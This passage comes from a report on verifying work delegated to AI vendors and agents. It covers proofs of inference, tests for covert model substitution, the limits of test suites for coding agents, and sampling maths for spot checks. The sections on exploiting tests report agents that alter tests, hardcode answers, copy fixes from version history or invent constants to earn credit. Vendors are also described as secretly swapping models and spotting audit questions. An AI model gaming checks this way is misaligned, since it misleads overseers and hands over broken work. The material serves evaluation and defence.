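By default, though, a FlashProve proof checks only one token of the reply. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, points this out and presents a rival system that proves every token, including the random choices a model makes between likely words. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. For a model with 32 billion weights, a request of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents to prove, so proofs for an agent that used a million tokens in requests of that size would cost about $16. Users may accept that cost for a contract but not for routine lookups.

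Sable is not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that a vendor would leak its secret weights after about 20,000 proofs, so the system suits only models with public weights. Ordinary inference also rounds decimals, and the rounding depends on the order in which the chip does its sums, so the same prompt can give different results. Solberg therefore replaces the model with a slightly different version that uses only whole numbers, and Sable proves the results of that version. The two versions agreed on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions in a text. On two newer models, the whole-number version scored within 1.7 percentage points of the original in tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. FlashProve also relies on a whole-number version. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to prove replies from models as vendors normally run them, but one proof for a model with only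 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds.

Methods that need less computation give weaker evidence. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the vendor returns compact fingerprints of the model's internal values, which can reveal a changed model, prompt or numerical precision. The delegator needs its own copy of the model to check them. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the vendor reveals only the values along one path through the network. Committing to the calculation takes the vendor about 6 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof by an older system, but the check would miss an error outside that path.

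### Selling one model and running another

Vendors have a motive to avoid providing evidence about how a result was produced. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines model substitution as covertly using a different model from the one the vendor advertises and bills for. A vendor can make this harder to detect by substituting the model on only some requests, or by recognising test questions and answering those with the advertised model. Without the vendor's cooperation, a delegator has only the returned text as evidence.

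Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, developed a test for this situation. The auditor sends, say, 200 ordinary prompts and runs its own copy of the advertised model to see how probable each token of the replies was. Unlikely tokens make a reply surprising. Each reply gets a score:

*z* = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

Honest vendors also use different settings, which shift the scores of all replies together. The auditor corrects for this by choosing the temperature (how random the model's choices are) that brings the average score as close to zero as possible. The auditor then counts the replies with *z* above 3 and accuses the vendor if there are more than honest settings would explain.

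In one version of the test, the limit was 7 such replies out of 200. A vendor that swapped 10% of requests would send about 20 substitute replies. But when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, many of those replies looked normal, and the test caught the vendor only 33% of the time. The test caught 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and request type. For each of 26 honest services, it raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of audits. Detection was worst for long replies from the previous release on the developer's own platform, never exceeding 7% even when the vendor swapped a quarter of the requests. In at least 79% of audits, the test flagged a service that openly adds its own instructions to each prompt, although extra instructions don't mean a different model.

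The test is hard to apply to an agent because the auditor needs the model's weights, which rules out closed models, as well as the exact prompt and reply. The purchasing agent sees only one final table, not the prompts and replies from perhaps hundreds of exchanges between the remote agent and its model.

Services sometimes make false claims about which model they provide. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where they send the requests. They found 17 such services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers, and tested 24 model offerings from three of them. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which compares answers to selected questions with those of known models. Two services sold a model as GPT-5 whose answers most closely matched those of GLM-4-9B, a small open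 model. Zhang and colleagues stress that such a match supports but does not prove a model's identity. The result of 11 out of 24 is also not a fair estimate for ordinary vendors, because most shadow APIs are run by individuals who disclose little about themselves.

A quality check may not expose the swap. One service's GPT-4o-mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. On a set of hard science questions, Qwen scored 42.9% and the real GPT-4o-mini 44.6%, so a delegator who tried only questions like these would notice little difference. On competition mathematics, the scores were 3.3% and 14.4%. Conversely, Gemini 2.5 Flash's fingerprint matched at all three resellers, but its score on medical exam questions fell from 83.8% through Google to about 37% through the resellers. Either the fingerprint test was wrong or the right model was performing badly for another reason, and we can't determine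 which from these tests.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the fingerprint test's error rates on services they had set up themselves. It wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions. If 100 of 1,000 vendors substituted models, the test would flag 95 of them and 27 honest vendors, so 22% of its flags would be false. That is too many to justify cancelling a contract because of a flag, but a flag is a good reason to ask a vendor for attestation.

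### What a faithful run leaves open

Attestation can restore some visibility into how a result was produced. The wrapper around the supplier agent could record every page the agent opened, confirm that each connection reached the genuine register, and include the record in the signed hash. The purchasing agent would then have a reliable list of sources instead of the vendor's word. It could also tell whether the vendor had changed the measured program since the last order. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a FAR.AI report, similarly says that outside test results for a model are informative only if the vendor still runs the version the testers examined.

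A record of the pages an agent opened doesn't show how well it read them. The agent may open the right entry but copy the expiry date of the wrong certificate, or confuse two companies with the same name, and the signature on that row would still be valid. The record also covers only what happens inside the protected area. Jin and colleagues don't try to hide a user's input from the vendor, so under their design an employee of the vendor could still read the manufacturer's confidential supplier list and forward it.

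## Passing tests and correct code

When the result is software, the delegator can check it by running it. Suppose the manufacturer orders a patch (a set of changes to an existing program) for its purchasing system. The manufacturer's agent applies the patch, runs the program's tests and accepts the patch if they all pass. Researchers have measured the errors of this outcome check in unusual detail because AI companies use the same check to compare coding agents.

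### What a passing test shows

A test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. For example, a function that reports whether a year is a leap year might be tested on 2000, 2023 and 2024. A patch that only checks whether the year is divisible by four passes all three tests but gives the wrong answer for 1900 and 2100. Passing tests show that the code behaves correctly on the inputs tested, and testing every input is rarely possible. A function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need 585 years to cover them.

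SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, applies this check to real software, with 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue, such as a bug report, that the project's developers have since resolved. The agent receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the two sets of tests used to grade the patch. Tests in one set fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Tests in the other set pass both before and after the fix, and show whether the patch has broken anything else. The agent sees neither set, and its patch counts as correct only if every test passes. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

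Even these tests can miss errors. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The patch had to give a database password to another program through a channel that accepts only text. The developers' fix converts the password to text first. The test tried only the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 patches passed even though they lack the conversion and would fail on a password stored as a number.

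### Patches that pass and are wrong

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) made an early estimate of how many passing patches are wrong. They took 877 passing patches from three coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. When Wang and colleagues ran each project's full test suite, 7.8% of the patches failed.

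They then built PatchDiff, a program that searches for inputs on which an agent's patch and the original human fix behave differently:

1. It runs the project's tests, records which functions lead to the changed code, and picks up to ten that reach it most directly.
2. It shows both patches and the surrounding code to a language model, GPT-4o mini, and asks for a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. The model makes ten attempts for each function.
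3. It has the model repair faulty tests, in up to two rounds.
4. It runs each remaining test 20 times with each patch and discards tests with erratic results.

In one issue, SymPy, a program for symbolic mathematics, raised an error about imaginary coordinates when creating an ordinary point with automatic evaluation turned off. The agent's patch removed the error by skipping the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. PatchDiff generated a test that creates a point with an imaginary coordinate. The human fix still raised the error, but the agent's patch accepted the point.

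PatchDiff found a difference in 260 of the patches, or 29.6%. A difference isn't necessarily a fault, so Wang and colleagues examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 certainly right. They couldn't decide about the other 51 because the issue didn't specify the behaviour that differed. At that rate, about 74 of the 260 patches would be wrong. Another 23 patches failed the full set of developer tests without PatchDiff finding a difference, which brings the total to about 97 of 877, or 11%. This estimate counts every undecided patch as right. If they were all wrong, the share would be about 31%.

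The same numbers give a rough value for *b*, the chance that bad work passes. Of the three agents' 1,500 attempts, 623 didn't pass. If all 623 were wrong, 97 of 720 wrong patches passed the tests, so *b* is about 0.13. If some of the 623 were correct, *b* is higher.

Other researchers have reached similar or higher figures for wrong patches. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an earlier manual check of 251 patches from an agent using GPT-4, which found that 12.75% passed despite being wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a project that added tests to SWE-bench and exposed 345 patches that had wrongly passed. It recommends treating a passing patch as "a hypothesis about correctness". Yu and colleagues ran stronger tests on 11,041 passing patches from 30 leading agents and rejected 2,184 (19.8%). The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth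 place. Some of the rejected patches may have been correct, since generated tests can be too strict. Even so, a delegator who relies on ordinary project tests should expect at least one accepted patch in ten to be wrong.

### Patches that maintainers would refuse

A project's maintainers decide which patches to accept, and they may reject one that does what the issue asks because it is hard to read or ignores the project's conventions. In March 2026 METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, published a study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 patches by AI agents as they would review real ones. Two maintained scikit-learn, one Sphinx and one pytest. These are 3 of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified, and the patches covered 95 of its 500 tasks. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

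The maintainers weren't told whether a person or an AI had written each patch. The patches included 47 of the original human ones, which the projects had merged, or accepted into their code, years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so their judgments include a good deal of taste and chance. METR corrected for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. Suppose 60% of a model's patches pass the tests and maintainers would merge 25%. The corrected merge rate is 25/68, or 37%, and the gap between the pass rate and the merge rate shrinks from 35 percentage points to 23.

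Across the five models, the corrected gap between passing and merging averaged 24.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7. The uncorrected gap was 34.9 points. Maintainers would have refused roughly half of the passing patches, even after adjusting for how often they refused human-written ones.

The maintainers gave three main reasons for refusing a patch. Some patches didn't solve the problem or had bugs, some broke other code, and some were poorly written or didn't follow the project's standards. How often each reason came up changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches functionally wrong. On many tasks where earlier patches had failed the tests, Claude Opus 4's patches failed only on code quality. GPT-5 did much worse on code quality than the Anthropic models.

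METR doesn't present the gap as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt, while a human developer normally revises a patch after comments, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. The review was also artificial because the maintainers couldn't run the usual automatic checks, the issues were old, and some reviewers may have recognised the human patches. But METR helped the agents by removing leftover debugging files from their patches and telling reviewers to ignore missing tests. METR also found weak signs that merge rates were rising more slowly than test scores, but this trend disappeared when it looked only at the leading model of each period.

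Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, is now more than a year old. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, is a more recent but less direct measure. Open-source maintainers wrote the first version's criteria for a mergeable patch, and the second version sets stricter criteria on larger tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. The score is a weighted sum of the criteria a patch meets, with zero for any patch that fails an essential one, so it isn't the share of patches that maintainers would merge. The results still suggest that strong current models miss much of what maintainers want.

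### Tests that reject good patches

Tests can also reject correct code. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description for 59.4% of the tasks.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and required details that the description never mentioned. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the developers had invented for their own fix, so a working patch that uses any other name fails before the first test runs. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for features that weren't in the description. SymPy's developers had fixed three problems in one patch, but the benchmark's description covered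 only one, so agents that fixed only that one failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI audited only tasks that were hard for o3, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, not counting any faulty ones among the 362 that OpenAI didn't audit. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a separate audit that found a mismatch between the issue and the developers' patch in 13.6% of the tasks.

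METR's results look more favourable to the tests. The maintainers in its study also reviewed 31 failed patches, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. A sample that small is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%. The two results also measure different things, because a patch that fails a faulty test can still be wrong.

OpenAI also found that models can learn the answers to SWE-bench Verified in training, because the projects are public. Every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the human fixes or task descriptions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled Django's release notes, which gave the name of a parameter that the tests required. Such memory is little help with a manufacturer's private code, so a vendor's score on a public benchmark may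 overstate how well its agent will do on that code.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. Later in the year it audited SWE-Bench Pro too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. AI agents then investigated these tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole set, had put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

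Most of the faults in SWE-Bench Pro were overly strict tests and incomplete or misleading task descriptions, which can make a good patch fail. But some tests checked too little and let incomplete patches through. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the AI agents did so in 4.1%. A benchmark can therefore make agents look worse than they are on some tasks and better on others, and these errors may not cancel out.

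When a test fails, a delegator has reason to check the test before refusing the work. If the test requires a function name that the order didn't specify, the failure isn't the vendor's fault.

### Agents that exploit the tests

So far the wrong patches have mostly been honest mistakes. An agent may also work towards passing the tests instead of solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. It might alter a test, or write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers.

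ImpossibleBench, a benchmark by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, makes this behaviour easy to detect. One expected value in the visible tests is wrong, so every correct solution fails a test, and an agent can pass every test only by exploiting the tests. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes experiments on these problems with 20,111 agents, whose instructions banned changing the tests or writing special cases for the test inputs. A delegator could include a similar wrong value in the tests for a trial order. The order would have to state that the written description overrides the tests, because an honest agent might otherwise treat the wrong value as a requirement.

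On ordinary benchmarks, someone has to read the agent's steps to tell an exploit from a solution. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, did this for 3,810 passing runs. A program flagged suspicious commands, one language model judged each run, and a second challenged the verdict. They counted an exploit only if the record showed what the agent did, that it did so knowingly, and that it affected or was meant to affect the grade. On 31 runs where two human readers agreed, the system reached the same verdict every time. The results for SWE-Bench Pro were:

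| Model | Tasks passed and compared | Tasks with a confirmed exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 (24%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 (73%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 (11%) |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2 (2%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 (68%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 |

In most of the exploits, the agent copied the developers' fix from the project's version history, a stored record of all changes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro for this reason.

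The sharp fall in the newest models is encouraging, but Luo and colleagues don't attribute it to better alignment. The runs differed in whether the agents could reach the version history and the internet, which might explain part of the fall. They did rule out that the fall came mostly from tasks dropping out of the comparison when a model stopped copying and failed them. Fable 5 had exploited 24 (67%) of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed, so most of the fall remains when only those tasks are compared.

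A delegator can't apply these percentages directly to its own orders, because the fix for a new bug isn't in the version history yet. If the agent finds a fix in a public copy of the project, the delegator receives a working patch, though it may not have the right to use it. Such exploits mainly make benchmark scores a poor guide to a vendor's skill. A patch fitted to the tests does more direct harm, because it fails on real inputs. Luo and colleagues describe a run in which the agent had to calculate a long code from an image, and the task revealed the code's first six characters. The agent invented a constant that made its calculation produce those six characters, and it received full credit.

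*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far visible tests can mislead on larger jobs. Agents built 30 programs from scratch, ranging from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. They could run visible tests of each feature as often as they liked. Hidden tests then checked the same features in combination. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group the rows, while a hidden test would do both in one query.

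Every model scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests differed. The gap between the two scores grew by about 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. It never exceeded 21 points in programs under 10,000 lines, but above 25,000 lines it reached 100 points in the worst case, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. One agent's "compiler", which should have translated code for a computer to run, consisted of 2,900 lines that looked up memorised answers to the visible tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none reached zero, and giving the agents more time didn't reliably help.

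Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too strong because an honest programmer can also write two features that work separately but fail together. Either way, the delegator has a program that doesn't work, and the visible tests don't reveal the failure.

### Making the tests harder to pass with bad work

The simplest defence is to keep some tests hidden until delivery, much as Freivalds's check needs coin tosses that the vendor can't predict. Remote delegation makes this easy, since the delegator can run the tests on its own computer and never send them. The delegator should also run its own copy of the test files, in case the patch has changed them. Hiding tests prevents an agent from fitting its code to them, but weak tests can still pass incorrect code. SWE-bench hides its tests, yet 11% of the passing patches were wrong.

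Hidden tests can also leak. Luo and colleagues repaired one task by cutting off the version history that had revealed protected material. The original exploit failed when repeated, but one of seven new attempts found a readable copy of the hidden test elsewhere in the files. A delegator should therefore check everything it sends with the order for copies of the hidden tests. Telling a vendor which hidden tests failed also reveals information about them, so the delegator needs fresh tests for the final decision.

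Someone other than the vendor should write at least some of the tests, because a vendor that misread the order will build the same misreading into its own tests. Whoever writes the tests should work from the order alone. SWE-bench's tests came from developers who already had a particular fix in mind, which is how a name like `get_annotation` became a requirement.

A computer can generate far more test inputs than a person would write. Random inputs work poorly when faults are rare, though. The faulty leap-year function is wrong for 3 years in every 400, so 100 random years miss the fault 47% of the time. It helps to aim the inputs at likely mistakes, as Yu and colleagues do in two stages:

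- They identify the lines of code that a patch affects and have a language model write tests that run any lines the existing tests skip.
- They have a model write plausible but wrong patches, known as mutants, that pass all the existing tests. They then add tests that these mutants fail.

A mutant of the leap-year function that ignores the century rule would lead to a test for 1900. The method strengthened the tests for half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 2% for an earlier method without these two stages. To avoid new false rejections, Yu and colleagues also have a model loosen any test that depends on details of the human fix. But their method requires that fix, which a delegator ordering a patch wouldn't have.

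When nobody has written down the expected results, another version of the program can supply them. PatchDiff compares the agent's patch with the human fix. It found differences in 56 of 133 patches, while two general test generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, found none. A delegator without a human fix can compare the patched program with the old one instead, and ask the vendor to explain any change that the order didn't call for. Of the 22 patches that Wang and colleagues judged certainly wrong, 11 had broken something that worked before. The delegator could also compare several vendors' implementations of the same order. In each case, the delegator can use the differences to decide where to look, but still has to determine which version is right.

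A formal specification allows a stronger check than tests, because a proof that the code meets it can cover every input. For leap years, the specification would be that a year qualifies if it is divisible by 4 but not by 100, or if it is divisible by 400. A proof that the code follows this rule covers every year. Few delegated tasks are specified that exactly. Wang and colleagues couldn't judge 51 of their 77 patches because the issue left the intended behaviour open. In such cases, the delegator has to decide what the code should do before anyone can prove it correct.

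### What human review adds

Reviewers can catch faults that tests miss, as METR's maintainers did, but their attention is limited. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Roy, 2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries about patches written by AI. The practitioners didn't reject such patches on principle. The work of reviewing a patch depended on whether it had a limited scope, a stated reason that fitted the project and some validation beyond the automatic tests, and on whether a person would answer questions and take responsibility after the merge. A delegator can require all of these in its order without seeing how the agent works.

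Code review may also be getting less careful, which would make a reviewer's approval weaker evidence that code is correct. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) compares the work of 669 developers in 103 projects before and after those projects adopted coding agents. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. The same happened in a comparison group of 228 developers whose projects had no agents, so the agents were probably not the cause.

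Some faults get past both tests and reviewers. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) tracked 6,774 merged patches from five coding agents and 5,044 human patches from the same projects and period. The odds that a patch later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents. If 10% of human patches needed one, about 15% of agent patches would. People and agents may take on different kinds of work, which could explain some of the difference. In about 70% of cases, the agent that wrote the original patch also wrote the fix. That helps a delegator whose vendor will still repair its work after payment, but a short deadline for challenging a delivery could pass before the fault appears.

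## Checking a random sample against independent sources

A delegator can check a patch by running it, but it has to check a supplier table by comparing the rows with a source outside the table. At a minute a row, it may not have time for all 1,000. A spot check is a close check of a small part of the work, such as 100 rows. How much the check reveals depends on which source the purchasing agent uses and how it chooses the rows.

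### What makes a source independent

An independent source gets its data from somewhere other than the remote agent or the agent's own sources. Suppose the remote agent copied its addresses from a commercial directory, and the purchasing agent checks them against a second directory that buys its data from the first. Every mistake in the first directory also appears in the second, so the comparison misses them all, even if it covers the whole table.

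A link in the row isn't independent either, because the vendor chose it. The purchasing agent should instead search for the company on the register's own website.

Even the official register is only partly independent, since the order told the remote agent to use it. Comparing rows with the register exposes copying errors and invented companies, but not register entries that are out of date. To catch those, the purchasing agent could ask the body that issued the certificate, or call the company on a number that didn't come from the table. These checks take longer, so the purchasing agent might make them for only ten or twenty rows.

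### The false references in Deloitte's report

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system behind its penalties for jobseekers. The report cost 440,000 Australian dollars, according to Newsday (2025). Like a delegator with an opaque agent, DEWR received a finished document and had to decide whether to accept it.

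DEWR did check some of the references. Emails in DEWR's *Documents Released Under FOI*, a freedom-of-information release, show that three days before delivery its staff sent Deloitte a list of broken links in the footnotes, which they described as "formatting issues". But testing links couldn't expose the invented books and articles that had no link.

Chris Rudge, who studies health and welfare law at Sydney University, found one of these after DEWR published the report in July 2025. Paoli (2025) recounts in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* that the report credited Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university, with a book outside her field that Rudge had never heard of. His knowledge of her work was a source independent of the report. When a journalist followed up, Crawford confirmed that two books the report attributed to her didn't exist.

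Deloitte's first recheck of its own work was less thorough. On August 22 it assured DEWR that the errors were limited to the footnotes and the reference list. Five days later, DEWR forwarded another query from the journalist, about a quotation the report attributed to a judge. The report cited paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order, but the order has no such paragraphs.

Letters in a second release, DEWR's *Documents released under FOI*, show that Deloitte had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and complete citations, and that it confirmed these tools had probably contributed to the errors. DEWR had agreed to AI tools for analysing computer code. DEWR asked Deloitte to refund the final instalment of 97,587 Australian dollars, and Deloitte agreed. Deloitte corrected the report but maintained that the errors didn't affect its findings.

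DEWR eventually checked every reference. Its list for the final report has about 140 entries and marks 46 for review, some for small faults such as a misspelt name. About 20 entries cite something that DEWR couldn't find, although several of them repeat the same missing book. If DEWR had looked up ten entries at random before accepting the report, it would have had about an 80% chance of picking at least one of those 20. Looking up twenty would have raised the chance to about 96%.

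### The chance of catching a bad record

To calculate such percentages, suppose that *k* of the *N* rows in a table are bad and that the delegator checks *n* different rows at random. Write C(*N*, *n*) for the number of ways to choose *n* rows from *N*. All these samples are equally likely, and C(*N* − *k*, *n*) of them contain only good rows. So

chance of catching at least one bad row = 1 − C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

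Suppose 20 of the supplier table's 1,000 rows are bad and the purchasing agent checks 100 at random. The first row it draws is good with probability 980/1,000, the next with probability 979/999, and so on down to 881/901. Multiplying all 100 fractions gives about 0.12, so the agent catches at least one bad row about 88% of the time. If only one row is bad, the chance is 10%, because the sample covers a tenth of the table.

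| Bad rows among 1,000 | Chance of catching one with 100 checks | With 300 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 5 | 41% | 83% |
| 10 | 65% | 97% |
| 20 | 88% | 99.9% |

Finding a bad row in the sample doesn't prove that the table is unacceptable. The purchasing agent had decided to call a table good if no more than 10 of its rows contain an error. If it refuses every table whose sample of 100 rows contains an error, it will refuse 65% of tables with exactly 10 bad rows, which are good by its own standard, and accept 31% of tables with 11. The rule works much better away from the limit, refusing 19% of tables with two bad rows and 99.6% of tables with 50.

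### What a clean sample shows

If all 100 sampled rows are right, the other 900 may still contain errors. A useful question is how large the share of bad rows, *p*, could be before a clean sample became very unlikely. In a large table, a sample of *n* rows is clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For *n* = 100, the limit *p* is 2.95%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three. After finding no bad rows in a sample of 100, the purchasing agent can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 3% of the table is bad.

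An error rate of up to 3% still allows up to 30 wrong rows in a table of 1,000, three times the purchasing agent's limit. By the rule of three, the agent would need to check 300 rows without finding an error to bring the figure down to 1% at 95% confidence. The exact calculation for a table of 1,000 rows requires fewer, because each check also leaves fewer unchecked rows. The agent could rule out 11 or more errors at the same confidence with 238 clean rows, which would take about four hours to check.

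Here, "95% confidence" means only that if more than 3% of the rows were bad, a clean sample would turn up less than 5% of the time. The probability that this particular table is good also depends on how often the vendor delivers good tables, as in the earlier formula for the bad share of accepted work.

When the sample contains errors, the delegator can use the exact bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. For *x* bad rows in a sample of *n*, the bound is the value of *p* at which the chance of seeing *x* or fewer bad rows falls to 5%. Software can calculate it as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters *x* + 1 and *n* − *x*. For a sample of 100:

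| Bad rows in the sample | Upper limit for the bad share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% |
| 1 | 4.7% |
| 2 | 6.2% |
| 3 | 7.6% |

If 2 of 100 sampled rows are bad, the estimate for the whole table is about 20 bad rows, but the upper limit is roughly 60. deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, proposes using this bound to decide whether an AI system may go into use. To be 97.5% confident that the system fails in less than 5% of cases, an auditor can accept at most 11 failures in 400 cases, or 2.75%. The gap allows for the chance that the sample contains fewer failures than the system's true failure rate would predict.

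### Checks that miss errors

So far the purchasing agent has recognised every bad row it looked at. In practice, it might overlook a wrong digit in a registration number. Let α be the share of rows that are bad and *d* the detection rate, the probability that a check finds the fault in a bad row. Each check then finds a fault with probability α*d*, and

chance of at least one detection = 1 − (1 − α*d*)ⁿ

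With 2% bad rows and 100 perfect checks, the formula gives an 87% chance of detection. This is slightly below the earlier 88% because the formula allows for repeated rows, and the agent never checks the same row twice. The chance falls to 80% if *d* is 80%, and to 63% if *d* is 50%.

A source that isn't independent also lowers *d*. If half of the bad rows repeat mistakes in the register, a careful comparison with the register can find only the other half. Checking more rows against the register makes up for occasional carelessness but doesn't reveal the register's mistakes.

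A check can also flag a correct row by mistake. If it does this for only 1% of correct rows, a sample of 100 rows from a perfect table will produce at least one false flag 63% of the time. The purchasing agent should therefore recheck a flagged row, preferably against a different source, before accusing the vendor.

In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply the formula to a very weak check. Their system tests whether a vendor runs the language model it advertises. The vendor must cooperate by committing to a model in advance and recording some intermediate values with each answer. An auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's. After receiving an answer, the auditor reveals itself and demands a proof of how far the recorded values are from those of the promised model. Producing the proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as producing the answer, so it is practical only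 for a small sample.

In their example, the vendor cheats on 10% of requests and the check detects only 1% of the dishonest answers. Each audit then succeeds with probability 0.001. For a 95% chance of at least one detection, the auditor needs

*n* = log 0.05 / log(1 − 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 3,000

The rule of three gives the same answer, since 3/0.001 is 3,000. In their experiments, the check detected 42% to 99% of answers from a smaller substitute model, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of answers from the right model running at lower numerical precision, which costs the vendor less. About 70 audits would be enough at a detection rate of 42%, compared with about 2,300 at 1.3%.

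Guo and colleagues estimate that the check flags fewer than one honest answer in 100,000. Even so, an auditor who made 3,000 checks a day and acted on the first flag might accuse an honest vendor on up to 3% of days. They therefore tolerate up to three flags a day. This reduces the chance of accusing an honest vendor to less than one in ten million a day. It also reduces the chance of catching the cheating vendor in their example on any one day from 95% to about 35%. If that vendor kept cheating at the same rate for 30 days, its chance of never being caught would be about two in a million.

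### Why a larger delivery hardly needs a larger sample

The 3,000 audits are enough whether the vendor answers a million requests a day or a billion, because the chance that a random draw hits a dishonest answer depends on the share of answers that are dishonest. The total number of answers matters only when the sample covers a sizeable part of it. If 2% of rows are bad, a sample of 100 catches at least one bad row 88.1% of the time in a table of 1,000 rows and 86.7% of the time in a table of a million.

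A delegator that always checks 10% of a delivery checks too little of small deliveries and probably too much of large ones. It would check only five rows of a 50-row table but 100,000 rows of a million-row table, where a few hundred would usually be enough.

This holds only if the share of bad rows stays the same. If a million rows contain just 20 bad ones, a random sample of 100 has a 0.2% chance of including one of them. The delegator has to decide whether it cares about the error rate or about each individual error.

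### Rare, severe and clustered faults

A random sample is equally likely to include any row, however much harm an error in that row would do. One row with a fraudster's bank details could cost the manufacturer more than 20 misspelt addresses would, yet a sample of 100 rows has a 90% chance of missing it. No sample much smaller than the table would reliably include that row. The purchasing agent should therefore check every company's bank details before it pays a deposit, and use random checks for errors that would do little harm if missed.

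The delegator can also miss clustered errors, depending on how it samples. Suppose that all 20 bad rows belong to suppliers in one country and are next to each other. A random sample of 100 separate rows still has an 88% chance of catching at least one. But the purchasing agent might save time by checking ten random blocks of ten neighbouring rows instead. If the bad rows fill only two of the table's 100 blocks, this sample has the same number of rows but only a 19% chance of catching any.

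Random checks are less likely to catch a dishonest vendor that tampers in fewer places. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks random blocks of the calculations by which a vendor trains or runs a model. If the vendor has tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks, a check of ten blocks catches it about 65% of the time. The same check would catch it only 1% of the time if it could achieve its aim by tampering with one block. Jin and colleagues therefore expect an attacker to tamper with as few blocks as possible.

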